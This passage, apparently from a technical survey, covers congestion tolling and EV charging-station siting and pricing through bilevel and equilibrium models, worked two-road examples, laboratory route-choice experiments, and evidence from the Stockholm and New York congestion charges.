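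*Electric vehicle fast-charging facility location with endogenous queuing in path selection* (Wang, Dems and colleagues, 2026) puts the standard queuing model into an exact siting method. The planner chooses sites and numbers of chargers within a budget to serve as many long-distance trips as possible, and drivers take account of travel, charging and waiting time. The model has no prices. The method approximates each waiting-time curve by straight segments, selects a promising set of sites, computes how drivers would respond, and repeats. Within two hours per problem, it proved optimality on 91 of 120 problems from California and Québec. In the Californian tests, where a location had 150, 200 or 250 chargers, the wait stayed at zero until arrivals reached about 95 per cent of capacity, then rose steeply.

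The drivers in Wang, Dems and colleagues' model differ slightly from Wardrop drivers, because everyone making the same trip takes the same path. Suppose two identical stations lie on two equally long paths, and the whole group causes a one-minute wait wherever it charges. Whichever station the group uses, the other is a minute quicker, so no stable choice exists. Wardrop drivers would split between the stations. Wang, Dems and colleagues avoid the problem by accepting any path within a few minutes of the quickest and assuming that drivers pick the acceptable paths that suit the planner best. On a small network, the tolerance usually made no difference, but in one case the best plan covered 92.6 per cent of traffic with a five-minute tolerance and 90.7 per cent without it.

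The Beckmann potential approach still works if the wait at a station depends only on the number of cars there. *Congestion Reduction in EV Charger Placement Using Traffic Equilibrium Models* (2025) proves that a potential for such a model is convex, so every minimiser is an equilibrium. When drivers need different amounts of energy, a long charge delays the queue more than a short one, and a potential may not exist. *Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players* (2026) gives an example with just two stations.

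### Drivers who do not always choose the cheapest site

Wardrop's condition assumes that every driver notices every difference in cost. Many charging models use a logit rule instead, in which cheaper options attract more drivers but dearer ones keep some. In the two-road example, let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the costs of the two sites in hours, prices included, and let the share of drivers at site 1 be

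$$x_1 = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-5(c_2 - c_1)}} .$$

A site with a ten-minute advantage in combined travel time and price then attracts about 70 per cent of drivers. With equal prices, 84 per cent use site 1 and 16 per cent use site 2, and total travel time is 0.89. Opening site 2 is now worthwhile at equal prices if $K$ is below 0.11, so a planner who chooses sites first makes a mistake only when $K$ is between 0.11 and 0.125. The best price difference also falls, from 0.5 hours to 0.28. Travel time alone is the right measure only if drivers' inconsistent choices are errors and don't reflect real preferences, such as for a café at site 2. A city's gain from choosing sites and prices together therefore depends on how precisely its drivers respond to differences in travel time and price.

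*Stochastic Dynamic Pricing of Electric Vehicle Charging with Heterogeneous User Behavior* (Zhang, Ngoduy and colleagues, 2026) uses a logit rule to set hourly prices at 22 existing stations in Clayton, a suburb of Melbourne. A public authority maximises an index that gives equal weight to station revenue and drivers' benefits. Waiting space is limited, so a full station turns cars away. The model leaves out road congestion to save computing time. It searches for prices by drawing random price plans, keeping the best and drawing new plans close to them.

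Prices differ between neighbouring sites. At the largest station, on a university campus with 34 chargers, the price rises during the day, while a nearby 12-charger station becomes cheaper to draw away some of the demand. Compared with a tariff that distinguishes only peak and off-peak hours, hourly prices reduced the queuing penalty by about 73 per cent and raised the index by 93 per cent. However, average revenue fell by 42 per cent, so a private operator would have little reason to adopt them. The prices were found by random search, so better ones may exist. Because the sites are fixed, the study also cannot show whether adding a 23rd station would be more useful than changing prices.

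### Rival operators

In most cities, several companies run charging stations and each sets its own prices. Suppose one company owns site 1 and another owns site 2, and prices are again in hours. If the prices are $p_1$ and $p_2$, then $(p_1 - p_2)/2$ drivers use site 2 as long as both sites are in use. Each company's best price, given the other's, is

$$p_1 = 1 + \tfrac12 p_2 , \qquad p_2 = \tfrac12 p_1 .$$

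Both equations hold at $p_1 = \tfrac43$ and $p_2 = \tfrac23$, where neither company gains by changing its price. At these prices, a third of the drivers use site 2 and total travel time is 0.889, close to the minimum of 0.875.

Price competition works less well for deciding what to build. Site 2 earns $\tfrac29$, or 0.222, so its owner builds it whenever $K$ is below that, but the site reduces total travel time by only 0.111. If $K$ is 0.2, the owner profits from a site that costs nearly twice as much as the time it saves, because most of its revenue comes from customers taken from site 1. Drivers may still benefit. If site 1 charged the two hours allowed by a price cap when it had no rival, the new site lowers each driver's cost, including the price, from three hours to two.

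The entrant must also predict how its rival will respond. If it assumed the price at site 1 would stay at two hours, it would charge one hour, expect half the drivers and forecast revenue of 0.5. It would then build at a cost of 0.4 and lose money once its rival cut prices.

Pricing studies often hold rivals' prices fixed. Pan, Zhang and Xu (2025) do so in *Optimal Pricing of Electric Vehicle Charging on Coupled Power-Transportation Network*, for one company with a given set of stations, whose customers reach a Wardrop equilibrium over roads and chargers. They use sensitivity analysis to improve the company's prices step by step, and note that one can extend the method to competition by letting each company adjust in turn. In the example above, such rounds of adjustment converge to $\tfrac43$ and $\tfrac23$.

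Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating EV Charging Markets for Fairness*, apply this kind of procedure to four companies that choose both price and capacity. One hundred identical customers choose among the companies' stations by a logit rule, and the detours to the stations take 3, 5, 7 and 10 minutes. The most convenient stations have low capacity and high prices, and some customers drive further to pay less. If a planner distributes the same total capacity to minimise time, the total is 799.9 minutes. If the planner also wants times to be similar across stations, the total rises by 29 per cent to 1,028.3 minutes. A subsidy per unit of capacity, adjusted for each station, moves the market towards these more similar times.

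Wang, Hu and colleagues present this as a way to reduce unequal access between communities, but acknowledge that the model needs demographic data before it can address that question. Its customers all make the same trip and differ only in the station they choose. Those who drive further do so for a lower price, so equal times are not obviously fairer. Siting is also limited, because the four locations are given and the companies decide only how much to build at each.

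Firmer theoretical results are possible for simpler markets. *A Stackelberg game model for EV charging markets* (2025) proves that there is exactly one equilibrium in a market where stations set prices first and drivers then choose. In its experiments, when stations were evenly spread, prices and waiting times influenced drivers more than distance did.

In *Strategic Interactions in Multi-Level Stackelberg Games with Non-Follower Agents and Heterogeneous Leaders*, Aminikalibar, Farhadi and Chli (2026) model entry in three levels. A new company chooses its sites, then it and the established companies compete on price, and finally charging and non-charging drivers settle into an equilibrium. To evaluate one set of sites, the new company has to solve the price competition, and each trial price in that competition requires a new traffic equilibrium. The paper is an extended abstract and reports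 no numerical results. The researchers also argue that models which treat non-charging traffic as fixed can mislead companies about profits and about where to build. This is a fair criticism of their own Sioux Falls study, which treats that traffic as fixed.

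## Setting tolls when demand or drivers' preferences are unknown

Every method so far takes as given how many people want to travel and how they trade time against money. Forecasts of both are often wrong, so tolls based on them may not suit the actual traffic.

In the two-road example, suppose the planner expects a quarter of a unit of traffic. All of it should use road 1, where the marginal-cost toll is 0.25 hours. If one unit arrives instead, total travel time is 0.906 with that toll and 0.875 with the best toll, 0.5 hours. A revenue-maximizing operator who expects one unit charges 1 hour. If demand turns out to be half or double the forecast, that toll earns 11 per cent less than the best toll for the actual demand.

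A toll set for the wrong forecast can even be worse than no toll. In the earlier example where the planner may toll only one of three parallel roads, the best toll for 1.9 units of traffic is 0.25 hours. If only 1.5 units arrive, the same toll raises total travel time from 1.125 to 1.156.

### Cautious drivers

Beck and colleagues extend their model of revenue tolls to uncertain travel times. The drivers, rather than the traffic authority, are cautious, and they choose a route before they know whether an accident or roadworks will delay them. The authority knows the demand and exactly how cautious the drivers are.

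Each road $e$ may take up to $\Delta_e$ hours longer than usual. It would be too pessimistic to expect the worst everywhere, so the drivers of pair $w$ guard against full delays on at most $\Gamma_w$ roads. Optimisers call this budgeted uncertainty. The excess cost of a road, which must be zero if the pair uses it, becomes

$$s^w_e = a_e + b_e x_e + \tau_e + y^w_e \Delta_e - (\phi^w_v - \phi^w_u),$$

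where the $y^w_e$ solve

$$\max_y\ \sum_e \Delta_e\, x^w_e\, y_e \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_e y_e \le \Gamma_w, \quad 0 \le y_e \le 1 .$$

For each origin-destination pair, the feared delays fall on the roads where they would add most to the total travel time of its drivers. Finding these delays is a linear problem when traffic is fixed, so its optimality conditions can replace it. This adds two binary variables for every road and pair.

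Drivers' caution can raise or lower revenue, depending on which roads they distrust. In the example, if road 2 may take half an hour longer and road 1 is reliable, the best toll on road 1 rises from 1 hour to 1.25 and revenue from 0.5 to 0.78. If road 1 is unreliable instead, the best toll falls to 0.75 and revenue to 0.28.

On a 12-junction part of Sioux Falls, Beck and colleagues solved 28 revenue problems with and without cautious drivers, using random delays and budgets. Revenue was higher with cautious drivers in 27 of them, by 4 to 69 per cent. In the exception, the solver still had an optimality gap of 61 per cent after an hour, so it may have missed better tolls. In the smallest problem, one set of tolls is optimal in both cases, but caution raised revenue from 6,000 to 8,757, mainly because 600 drivers switched from a toll-free detour to the direct route.

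Part of the gain may come from how the model assigns delays. The budgets allow delays on up to 18 roads, more than a typical trip uses. The model puts any leftover delays on roads that the origin-destination pair does not use, and the optimistic assumption lets the authority choose those roads. Drivers who fear a delay on a toll-free detour are more willing to pay a toll.

The extra variables also slow the solver, which proved optimality on only 8 of the 28 problems when drivers were cautious, compared with 24 when they were not. The resulting tolls do not protect the authority against a wrong forecast.

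### Why testing the extremes is not enough

A planner who wants that protection has to test the tolls on a range of demands, including levels between the lowest and the highest. According to the August 2026 version of *Modeling Network Congestion under Demand Uncertainty Using Wardrop Principles*, a level in between can cause worse congestion than either extreme.

In its example, 100 drivers go from junction 2 to junction 3, 20 go from 1 to 3, and one goes from 1 to 2. Three of the 20 go through junction 2, so the road from 2 to 3 carries 103 cars. When demand from 1 to 2 rises from one car to four, traffic on the road from 1 to 2 slows down, and one of the three switches to the direct road from 1 to 3. The road from 2 to 3 then carries 102 cars.

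That example shows only that extra demand can relieve the busiest road. In Braess's network without tolls, the worst case for the connecting link occurs at an intermediate demand. The link carries 0.5 units when demand is 0.5, one unit when demand is 1, and nothing when demand is 2. If it runs through a village, a planner who tests only demands of 0.5 and 2 will miss the heaviest traffic there.

An optimiser can instead search the whole range for the worst demand. The 2026 study tested this on parts of the Sioux Falls network with up to 18 junctions and no tolls. In 441 of 450 problems, the optimiser found the worst demand and proved it was the worst, within two hours each. To choose tolls, a planner would have to repeat the search for every candidate set.

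### Tolls that suit every level of demand

On some networks, including the two-road example, a single set of tolls is optimal whatever the demand. When demand is above half a unit, the system optimum has $x_1$ exactly half a unit higher than $x_2$, and a half-hour toll on road 1 produces the same split. When demand is below half a unit, everyone uses road 1 both in the system optimum and under the toll. The planner who expected a quarter of a unit could therefore have charged half an hour at no loss.

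*Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* proves that such tolls exist whenever every road has a delay of the form $t_e^0 + a_e x_e^\beta$ with the same power $\beta$, known as a shifted monomial. The reason takes two lines. At the system optimum, every route in use has the lowest value of

$$\sum_{e \in r} \big(t_e^0 + (\beta+1)\, a_e x_e^\beta\big), \quad \text{or, divided by } \beta + 1, \quad \sum_{e \in r} \Big(\frac{t_e^0}{\beta+1} + a_e x_e^\beta\Big).$$

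At an equilibrium with tolls, every route in use has the lowest value of $\sum_{e \in r} (t_e^0 + \tau_e + a_e x_e^\beta)$. The two conditions are identical if

$$\tau_e = -\frac{\beta}{\beta+1}\, t_e^0 .$$

This formula includes neither the demand nor the capacity of the road. It gives a subsidy equal to half the empty-road time when delays are affine and 80 per cent of it when $\beta = 4$.

In the two-road example, a half-hour subsidy on road 2 has the same effect as a half-hour toll on road 1, so a planner who doesn't want to pay drivers can charge the toll instead. If the planner can number the junctions so that every road leads from a lower number to a higher one, they can add a charge to each road proportional to the increase in number. All routes between the same origin and destination then cost the same amount more, and a large enough charge makes every toll positive. Networks with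 loops, such as cities with two-way streets, may need some subsidies.

In Braess's network, a toll on the shortcut link equivalent to half an hour of travel time is optimal at every level of demand. Drivers still benefit from the link when traffic is light, which they couldn't if the planner closed it, and they avoid it when traffic is heavy.

For any other form of delay function, no such tolls exist for some pair of parallel roads, one with that delay and the other with the same delay plus a constant. If the roads take $x + x^2$ and $1 + x + x^2$ hours, the best toll on the quicker road is $(1+2d)/(2+3d)$ hours once demand $d$ exceeds a third. This toll rises from 0.56 towards 0.67 as demand grows, so a fixed toll of 0.6 hours would always be within 0.07 hours of the best one.

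The result also assumes that the planner can toll every road, that all drivers value time equally, and that nobody stays at home because of the tolls. When people can stay at home, the best toll level changes with demand.

### When the planner does not know how drivers value money

If the planner knows the distribution of drivers' values of time, the linear programs described earlier find tolls that produce the system optimum. Brown and Marden (2019), in *Can Taxes Improve Congestion on All Networks?*, study what tolls can achieve without that knowledge. A driver with sensitivity $s$ counts a toll $\tau$ as $s\tau$ hours, and the planner knows only that sensitivities lie between zero and some maximum $S$. The planner sets each road's toll by a rule that depends only on that road's delay function and current traffic, so the rule doesn't have to change when other roads open or close. Marginal-cost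 tolls that vary with traffic follow such a rule.

They proved that any rule of this kind that lowers the price of anarchy over all networks must make total travel time on some network longer than it would be without tolls.

Brown and Marden's example adds a separate long road to Braess's network. Suppose the long road takes 2.9 hours. (They use three hours, which leaves some drivers indifferent.) Without tolls, both units of traffic stay on Braess's network, each trip takes two hours, and total travel time is 4. The planner then charges marginal-cost tolls, so the toll on each of the two congestible roads equals the traffic on it. One unit of drivers counts the tolls in full and the other ignores them.

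For drivers who take the tolls into account, even the best route through Braess's network now amounts to three hours of travel time and tolls combined, so they switch to the long road. This leaves the network less crowded, and the other drivers move onto the link. They now each use both congestible roads, which become as full as before, so their trips still take two hours. Total travel time rises to 4.9.

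The general proof has three steps:

1. On some small networks, the untolled traffic is already optimal, for instance where two roads in a row run beside a single road with the same combined delay. A rule that never does harm must leave that traffic alone. Only tolls of the form $\kappa_1 t_e(x_e) + \kappa_2 x_e t_e'(x_e)$ pass these tests, with $\kappa_1 > -1/S$ and $0 \le \kappa_2 \le \kappa_1 + 1/S$.
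2. If $\kappa_2 = 0$, tolls are proportional to delays, so nobody changes route. A rule that helps anywhere must therefore have $\kappa_2 > 0$.
3. For any such rule, there is a version of the network above on which it does harm. One group has sensitivity $S$ and the other a much lower one. Total time rises from $4 + \gamma/2$ to $4 + \gamma$, where $\gamma = S\kappa_2/(1 + S\kappa_1)$.

The exceptions are parallel roads and sets of parallel roads joined end to end, where every rule that passes the tests in step 1 is harmless. The simplest such rule is to charge marginal-cost tolls, converted into money at the lowest value of time of any driver, which belongs to the drivers most sensitive to tolls.

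In the earlier mix, 40 per cent of drivers value an hour at £8 and the rest at £20. In the two-road example, a toll on each road of £8 times its traffic gives the optimal total travel time of 0.875. Using the average value of £15.20 instead gives 0.887, which is still better than no tolls. With only half a unit of traffic, however, the £15.20 toll pushes some drivers onto the slow road and the total is 0.262, whereas the £8 toll leaves everyone on road 1 and the total is 0.25.

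With affine delays and values of time between £8 and £20, the £8 rule keeps total travel time within 10 per cent of the optimum on any set of parallel roads. Without tolls, total travel time can be a third above the optimum.

### Learning tolls from the traffic

A planner can try different tolls and observe how drivers respond instead of forecasting it. In *Achieving Target Equilibria in Network Routing Games without Knowing the Latency Functions*, Bhaskar, Ligett and colleagues (2014) assume that the planner knows the network, the demand and a target traffic pattern, but none of the delay functions. After setting each set of tolls, the planner sees only how much traffic settles on each road.

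Their method keeps a set of delay functions and tolls that could still be right, and repeatedly tries the guess at its centre. If the guessed tolls do not produce the target traffic, some drivers must have chosen a route whose guessed delay plus toll is higher than another's. That choice gives a linear inequality that the true delays satisfy and the guess violates, so the planner can discard about half the set. The planner may never learn the true delays, since very different delay functions can produce the same traffic, but the method finds tolls that work or establishes that none exist. It also allows for roads that the planner may not toll.

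In the two-road example, two trials are enough to find the toll that produces a target level of traffic. Tolls of 1 and 0.8 hours on road 1 result in traffic of 0.5 and 0.6 there. With affine delays, traffic changes linearly with the toll as long as both roads stay in use, so a planner who wants traffic of 0.75 on road 1 can extrapolate to a toll of 0.5 hours.

The number of trials depends on the network. In the table, $m$ is the number of roads, delays are affine, and the figures leave out logarithmic factors.

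| Network | Trials that are enough |
|---|---|
| Any network, any number of pairs | a polynomial in the size of the input |
| One origin-destination pair | about $m^2$ |
| Series-parallel | about $m$ |

No method can do much better than the one in the last row, because even on parallel roads the number of trials must grow in proportion to $m$. If traffic needs a week to settle, one trial for each of the 76 roads in Sioux Falls would take almost a year and a half.

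These counts ignore the extra travel time that trial tolls can cause. In the two-road example, a trial toll of 1.5 hours adds 0.375 hours to total travel time, so one day of that trial cancels three days of savings from the best toll. Bhaskar and colleagues also allow a simulation to replace real drivers, but a simulator needs its own delay functions. The planner must also already have a target, so the method suits limiting traffic past a school better than minimizing travel time, because computing the system optimum requires the delay functions.

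Maddux, Maljkovic and colleagues (2025), in *No-Regret Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Application to Electric Ride-Hailing*, present a method for an authority that observes only its own cost and has no target pattern or traffic counts. The authority sets charging prices, waits for ride-hailing companies to settle, and records the cost. The method fits a smooth surface to the costs so far, with a margin of error that is wide where the authority has tried few prices. The authority next tries the prices with the lowest cost at the lower edge of that margin, so it tends to choose prices that have a low estimated cost or that it has not yet tried.

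"No-regret" means that the average extra cost per round, compared with the best prices, shrinks towards zero. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest cost, the method needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, or about 10,000 for $\varepsilon = 0.01$. In each round the authority must also wait for the companies to come close to equilibrium. For a standard choice of surface, the guarantee weakens quickly as the number of prices grows, so it is of little use for a city with dozens of tolls.

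The test had only two prices, one for the outskirts and one for downtown, and three companies instead of a mass of independent drivers. The authority wanted the cars spread evenly between the districts, so it scored prices by how uneven the spread was, with lower scores being better. Prices of 1 and 2, in proportion to the revenue available in each district, gave a score of 0.22. In 25 rounds, the first five with random prices, the method found prices of 1.92 and 4.99, with a score below 0.0001. The average score over all rounds was about 0.06.

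Those prices are much higher than necessary. In this model all three fleets are fully in use, so only the difference between the two prices affects where the cars go. Prices of 0.1 and about 3.19 would spread the cars just as evenly and cut the companies' charging bills by more than half. The method did not favor the lower prices because regret includes only the authority's cost.

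## Checking a computed plan and the behaviour it assumes

A planner with a computed plan should first check that the numbers are correct for the model, which takes only computing time. Checking whether real drivers behave as the model assumes requires experiments and traffic data.

### Recomputing the equilibrium

The planner fixes the tolls, prices and sites at their final values and recomputes the equilibrium with a different program, since one that shares code with the first may repeat its mistakes. The second program should preferably use another algorithm and start from another traffic pattern. The equilibrium gap, which compares drivers' generalised travel costs with those on the least-cost routes, must then be too small to account for the predicted improvement.

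That is a stricter test than it sounds. In the two-road example, a half-hour toll on road 1 lowers total travel time from 1 to 0.875, an improvement of 0.125. Suppose the solver leaves some drivers on road 2 when it computes the equilibrium without the toll:

| Equilibrium gap | Drivers wrongly on road 2 | Computed total without the toll | Error as a share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.880 | 96% |
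| 0.01 | 6.8% | 0.941 | 47% |
| 0.001 | 2.2% | 0.979 | 17% |
| 0.0001 | 0.7% | 0.993 | 6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.07% | 0.9993 | 0.6% |

Even when the gap is 0.1, which is smaller than the improvement, the resulting error hides nearly all of the improvement. This error is roughly proportional to the square root of the gap, so reducing the gap by a factor of 100 reduces the error only by a factor of about 10.

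Errors in the computed flows matter much less at the equilibrium with the toll. Total travel time is at its minimum there, so putting 2 per cent of the drivers on the wrong route adds less than 0.001. The planner should therefore recompute the equilibrium without the plan as carefully as the one with it.

Recomputing a plan's result shows what the plan achieves, but not that it is the best plan. In the earlier revenue problem with a badly chosen $M$, an independent program would confirm that the solver's toll earns 0.375. Trying a few other tolls would reveal the mistake, because a toll of one hour earns 0.5.

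### Looking for other equilibria

Where some delays are constant, several equilibria are possible, and the planner can compute how much the result might vary. All these equilibria have the same road costs, so traffic can shift only between routes that are cheapest at those costs, and only while each road's delay stays the same. These conditions are linear, so one linear program can find the equilibrium with the least revenue and another the one with the most. The same method gives the range of traffic past a school.

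This does not work when the delay on one road depends on traffic on another, since different equilibria may then have different road costs. The planner can start the solver from several traffic patterns to look for a second equilibrium, but finding none does not prove that there is only one.

### Bounds and changed inputs

The next step is to compare the plan with a relaxation, such as the system optimum when the aim is to minimise total travel time. An approximate system optimum is not a bound. Suppose the solver stops with 0.7 of the traffic on road 1, for a total of 0.88. The plan with the half-hour toll has a total of 0.875, so it seems to be better than the best possible plan.

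The same calculation gives a valid lower bound. Total travel time is convex here, so its tangent at the current pattern never lies above it. The marginal costs at that pattern are 1.4 hours on road 1 and 1.6 on road 2, so the tangent is lowest with everyone on road 1, where its value is $0.88 + 1.4 - 1.46 = 0.82$. The solver should run until the total is close to the bound.

Then the planner should vary the inputs, including demand and the delay functions. The half-hour toll is based on road 2 taking an hour when empty. If it takes half an hour, total travel time is 0.75 with or without the toll, and if it takes less than that, the toll increases total travel time.

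The shape of a delay function matters too. Suppose road 1 takes $x_1^4$ hours instead of $x_1$. Both formulas give one hour when everyone uses the road, so a planner who has measured only today's traffic cannot tell them apart. If the planner assumes $x_1$, the forecast is that the half-hour toll will cut both traffic and travel time on road 1 by 25 per cent. In fact traffic falls by 11 per cent and travel time by 39 per cent, and total travel time drops to 0.67 instead of 0.875.

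### What each kind of evidence can test

A congestion model combines assumptions about how drivers choose routes, how many people travel and how long a trip takes at a given level of traffic, and few studies test all three.

| Evidence | Route choice | Number of trips | Delay functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory games | tested | fixed by the experimenter | fixed by the experimenter |
| Tracking of vehicles | tested | not tested | not tested, because measured times replace them |
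| Traffic and speeds before and after a charge | only in combination with the rest | tested | tested, if the study measures both traffic and speeds |

Comparing a forecast with the outcome of a charge tests everything at once, which makes an error hard to trace.

### Route choice in the laboratory

Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007), in *Commuters route choice behaviour*, had groups of 18 students choose between a main road and a side road 200 times, for money. With $n$ drivers on it, the main road took $6 + 2n$ units of time and the side road $12 + 3n$. The experimenters told the students only that the main road was quicker if both roads had the same number of drivers. At equilibrium, 12 students take the main road and 6 the side road, and every trip takes 30 units.

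On average the students came very close. The mean number on the side road was 5.98 over six sessions in which they learned only their own travel time, and 6.06 over six in which they also learned the time on the other road. But the numbers fluctuated to the end, with a standard deviation of between 1.5 and 1.9 drivers in every session. About 44 per cent of the students tended to leave a road after a bad trip, and another 14 per cent tended to do the opposite, perhaps because they expected the others to leave. Students who switched more often earned less.

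These fluctuations increase total travel time, because the drivers on an overcrowded road lose more time than the others gain. Deviations of that size raise the total to about 3 per cent above its equilibrium value. *The Physics of Traffic and Regional Development* (2013) argues that Wardrop equilibrium systematically underestimates travel times for this reason. In the students' game, the system optimum is only 0.2 per cent better than the equilibrium, so a perfect toll would reduce travel time by far less than the fluctuations increase it.

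Braess's network is a harder test, because drivers who behave as the model predicts all end up worse off. *Choice of routes in congested traffic networks* (Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues, 2009) reports that players still converged on the equilibrium when playing for real money. *Effects of Prior Investment and Personal Responsibility in a Simple Network Game* (Aoki, Ohtsubo and colleagues, 2007) describes the design. Each of two routes had one road with a fixed cost of 210 and one whose cost was 10 times the number of drivers on it. With 18 players split evenly, a trip cost 300. A free link between the routes raised the equilibrium cost to 360, with everybody on the link. Players received 420 minus their cost, so the link halved their earnings from 120 to 60. Three groups played 40 rounds without the link and then 40 with it, and three did the reverse. By the last round with the link, every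 player was using it.

Aoki and colleagues repeated the game with 144 students in Japan and got nearly the same result, although a few players kept avoiding the link until the end. Before trying the link, 83 of the students said they preferred the network with it, but only 10 did after playing 40 rounds with it.

The equilibrium may be easy to spot in a simple network, so *Degrading network capacity may improve performance* (Gisches and Rapoport, 2012) used four routes, to which two links added two more. At equilibrium, the links raise the cost of a trip from 190 to 240 and leave the four old routes empty. The 180 students played in groups of 18, for 60 rounds with the links and then 60 without. In the last ten rounds with the links, an average of 15.8 of the 18 players used the new routes in groups that saw everyone's choices, and 14.9 in groups whose members saw only the traffic on their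 own route. The students with less information earned 11 per cent more while the links were open, because they took longer to reach the costlier equilibrium.

None of these games had a toll, but Knorr, Chmura and Schreckenberg (2014) included a toll road in three laboratory experiments. Pickhardt and Meinhold, in *Road Pricing and Access Burden Avoidance*, compared no toll, a toll that creates Braess's paradox and the highest toll that does not. Their design is closer to the planner's problem, but it tests how people respond to given tolls, not whether a bilevel model finds the best ones.

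### Routes on real roads

Commuters have more routes to choose from than laboratory subjects do, and they travel in less regular conditions. In *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, Zhu and Levinson (2015) used GPS devices to record the trips of 143 drivers in Minneapolis and St Paul for up to 13 weeks in 2008. They estimated road speeds from the same cars and compared each of 25,157 trips with the quickest route.

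Only 34 per cent of all trips, and 13.5 per cent of commutes, followed the quickest route exactly. But about half the trips were less than 30 seconds slower, and almost 90 per cent were less than five minutes slower. The average commute in the area takes 24 minutes.

The study probably overstates how often drivers choose badly. It averages speeds over several weeks for each part of the day, so a driver who avoided a jam on a particular morning may count as having taken a slow route. It also counts a stop of under five minutes, such as dropping off a child, as part of the trip.

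The planner can build this tolerance into the checks. Suppose drivers in the two-road example ignore differences of less than five minutes. Without a toll, up to 4 per cent of them may be on road 2, and with the half-hour toll, traffic on road 1 may be between 0.71 and 0.79. The improvement is between 0.083 and 0.125, so the toll is still worthwhile. If drivers ignored differences of up to 15 minutes, the improvement could vanish. Zhu and Levinson cite work in which a charge makes traffic worse when drivers switch slowly enough.

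Individual deviations from the quickest route can also cancel out in the total flows. Yildirimoglu and Kahraman (2018), in *Searching for empirical evidence on traffic equilibrium*, used about 190,000 taxi trips in Shenzhen, China. They measured travel times from the taxis' GPS records and calculated how many taxis would have passed each junction if every driver had taken the quickest route. In the morning peak, only 28 per cent of the taxis had done so, yet the calculated numbers explained 89 per cent of the variation in the actual ones. The same calculation explained 75 per cent when it used the routes that would be quickest on empty roads, and 60 per cent when it used routes chosen by marginal cost, as in a system optimum.

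The start and end points of the trips already determine much of the traffic, so the evidence that drivers respond to congestion is the rise from 75 to 89 per cent. Taxi drivers know a city better than most people, so the result may not fully apply to other drivers. It still suggests that a planner can trust the model's prediction of how much traffic each road carries more than its prediction of which drivers are on it.

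### Stockholm's forecasts

In 2006 Stockholm ran a seven-month trial of a charge on drivers who crossed a cordon around the inner city. According to *The Stockholm congestion charges* (2014), the trial cut traffic across the cordon by about 20 per cent. The city made the charge permanent in 2007, after a referendum. Börjesson, Eliasson and colleagues (2012) studied the first five years in an earlier paper, also titled *The Stockholm congestion charges*, and found that the reduction grew slightly over time once they allowed for outside factors.

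Planners had forecast the effects with a static traffic model. *Accuracy of congestion pricing forecasts* (Eliasson, van Amelsfort and colleagues, 2012) compared the forecasts with what happened. The model predicted traffic at bottlenecks, driving in the centre, public transport use and the effects on ring roads well enough for planners to draw the right conclusions, and it did considerably better than experts' unaided judgement. It did not predict the large fall in queuing times.

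*The role of volume-delay functions in forecasting and evaluating congestion charging schemes* (2015) is more critical, finding that the model overestimated the fall in traffic and substantially underestimated the fall in travel times. Since most of the economic benefit comes from time savings, the forecast made the charge look much less useful than it was. These errors are of the same kind as in the example above, where the planner used $x_1$ instead of $x_1^4$. Steeper delay functions, the obvious remedy, made only a marginal difference, and the study attributes the error to the static model itself.

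Static models do not always fail in this way. West, Börjesson and Engelson found that the forecast for Gothenburg's 2013 charge was close to the observed traffic and time savings in the peak. Outside the peak, traffic fell by more than forecast.

### New York's charge

Since January 2025, New York has charged vehicles that enter Manhattan's central business district. NBER's *Impact of New York City's Congestion Pricing Program* gives the initial rates as $9 a day for a car between 5 am and 9 pm on weekdays, with shorter hours at weekends, and $14.40 to $21.60 for trucks and buses.

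Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing*, compared Google Maps speeds in New York with those in other cities and estimated that the charge raised speeds inside the zone by 11 per cent. Their estimate was 15 per cent in an earlier version of the paper, *The Short-Run Effects of Congestion Pricing in New York City*. Speeds also rose outside the zone, mostly on roads that lead to it. Trips that never enter the zone far outnumber those that do, so their small savings make up most of the drivers' gains. In the earlier version, Cook and colleagues estimated these gains at $14.3 million a week or more, before any use of the revenue.

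A model with fixed demand could not have predicted this pattern, because in it the charge can only divert through traffic onto the roads around the zone. In New York, some drivers stopped making the trip by car. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Has New York's Congestion Pricing Reduced Congestion?* reports that about 80,000 fewer vehicles enter the zone on a typical day, a fall of 12 per cent, though this figure comes from supporters of the charge. *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) finds that public transport gained passengers and that responses varied by neighbourhood.

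Cook and colleagues infer that the city's congestion functions are steep, meaning that a small drop in traffic produces a large gain in speed. A rough calculation supports this. An 11 per cent rise in speed shortens travel times by about 10 per cent, whereas the usual Bureau of Public Roads formula predicts a reduction of only about 5 per cent for a 12 per cent drop in traffic on a road at practical capacity. The comparison is loose because vehicles entering the zone are only part of the traffic inside it, and because the formula would predict a larger reduction on a road far above capacity.

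Averages also hide large differences between streets. The Eno Center reports that speeds on Eighth Avenue north of Times Square rose from 7.6 to 15.5 miles per hour, while those on 42nd Street near Grand Central fell from 3.9 to 1.7. Findings on pollution also differ. Cook and colleagues find little effect on air quality, whereas *How Congestion Pricing Proved the Haters Wrong and Is Changing New York* (2026), published by Streetsblog NYC, which supports the charge, cites Cornell researchers who found a larger fall in pollution than in Stockholm or London.

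None of these evaluations, in Sweden or New York, compares the charge with one that a bilevel model would have chosen. They give evidence about two parts of such a model, the number of trips and the delay functions, but not about how good its tolls would be.

### Queues and departure times

A static model relates the delay on a road to the current traffic, but the wait in a queue depends on how many cars have built up since the queue began. Suppose a bridge can serve 1,000 cars an hour. From seven to eight, 1,200 cars an hour arrive, and after that 600 an hour. By eight o'clock 200 cars are waiting and the wait is 12 minutes. The queue clears at half past eight, by which time drivers have lost a total of 150 hours.

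If a charge removes 10 per cent of the peak traffic, only 80 cars are waiting at eight, and the total loss falls by 68 per cent to 48 hours. Under the Bureau of Public Roads formula, with a capacity of 1,000, the delay per car would fall by 34 per cent. In a real network the difference can be larger, because a long queue also blocks junctions that drivers going elsewhere need.

Departure times matter just as much. If 200 of the peak drivers left after eight instead, there would be no queue. A static model that averages traffic from seven to nine shows no change, because it has 900 cars an hour in both cases. Drivers do change their departure times in response to charges. A large truck pays $5.40 to enter New York's zone at night and $21.60 during the day, and Streetsblog NYC reports that the charge seems to have helped move deliveries to the night.

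### Tolls that change over the day

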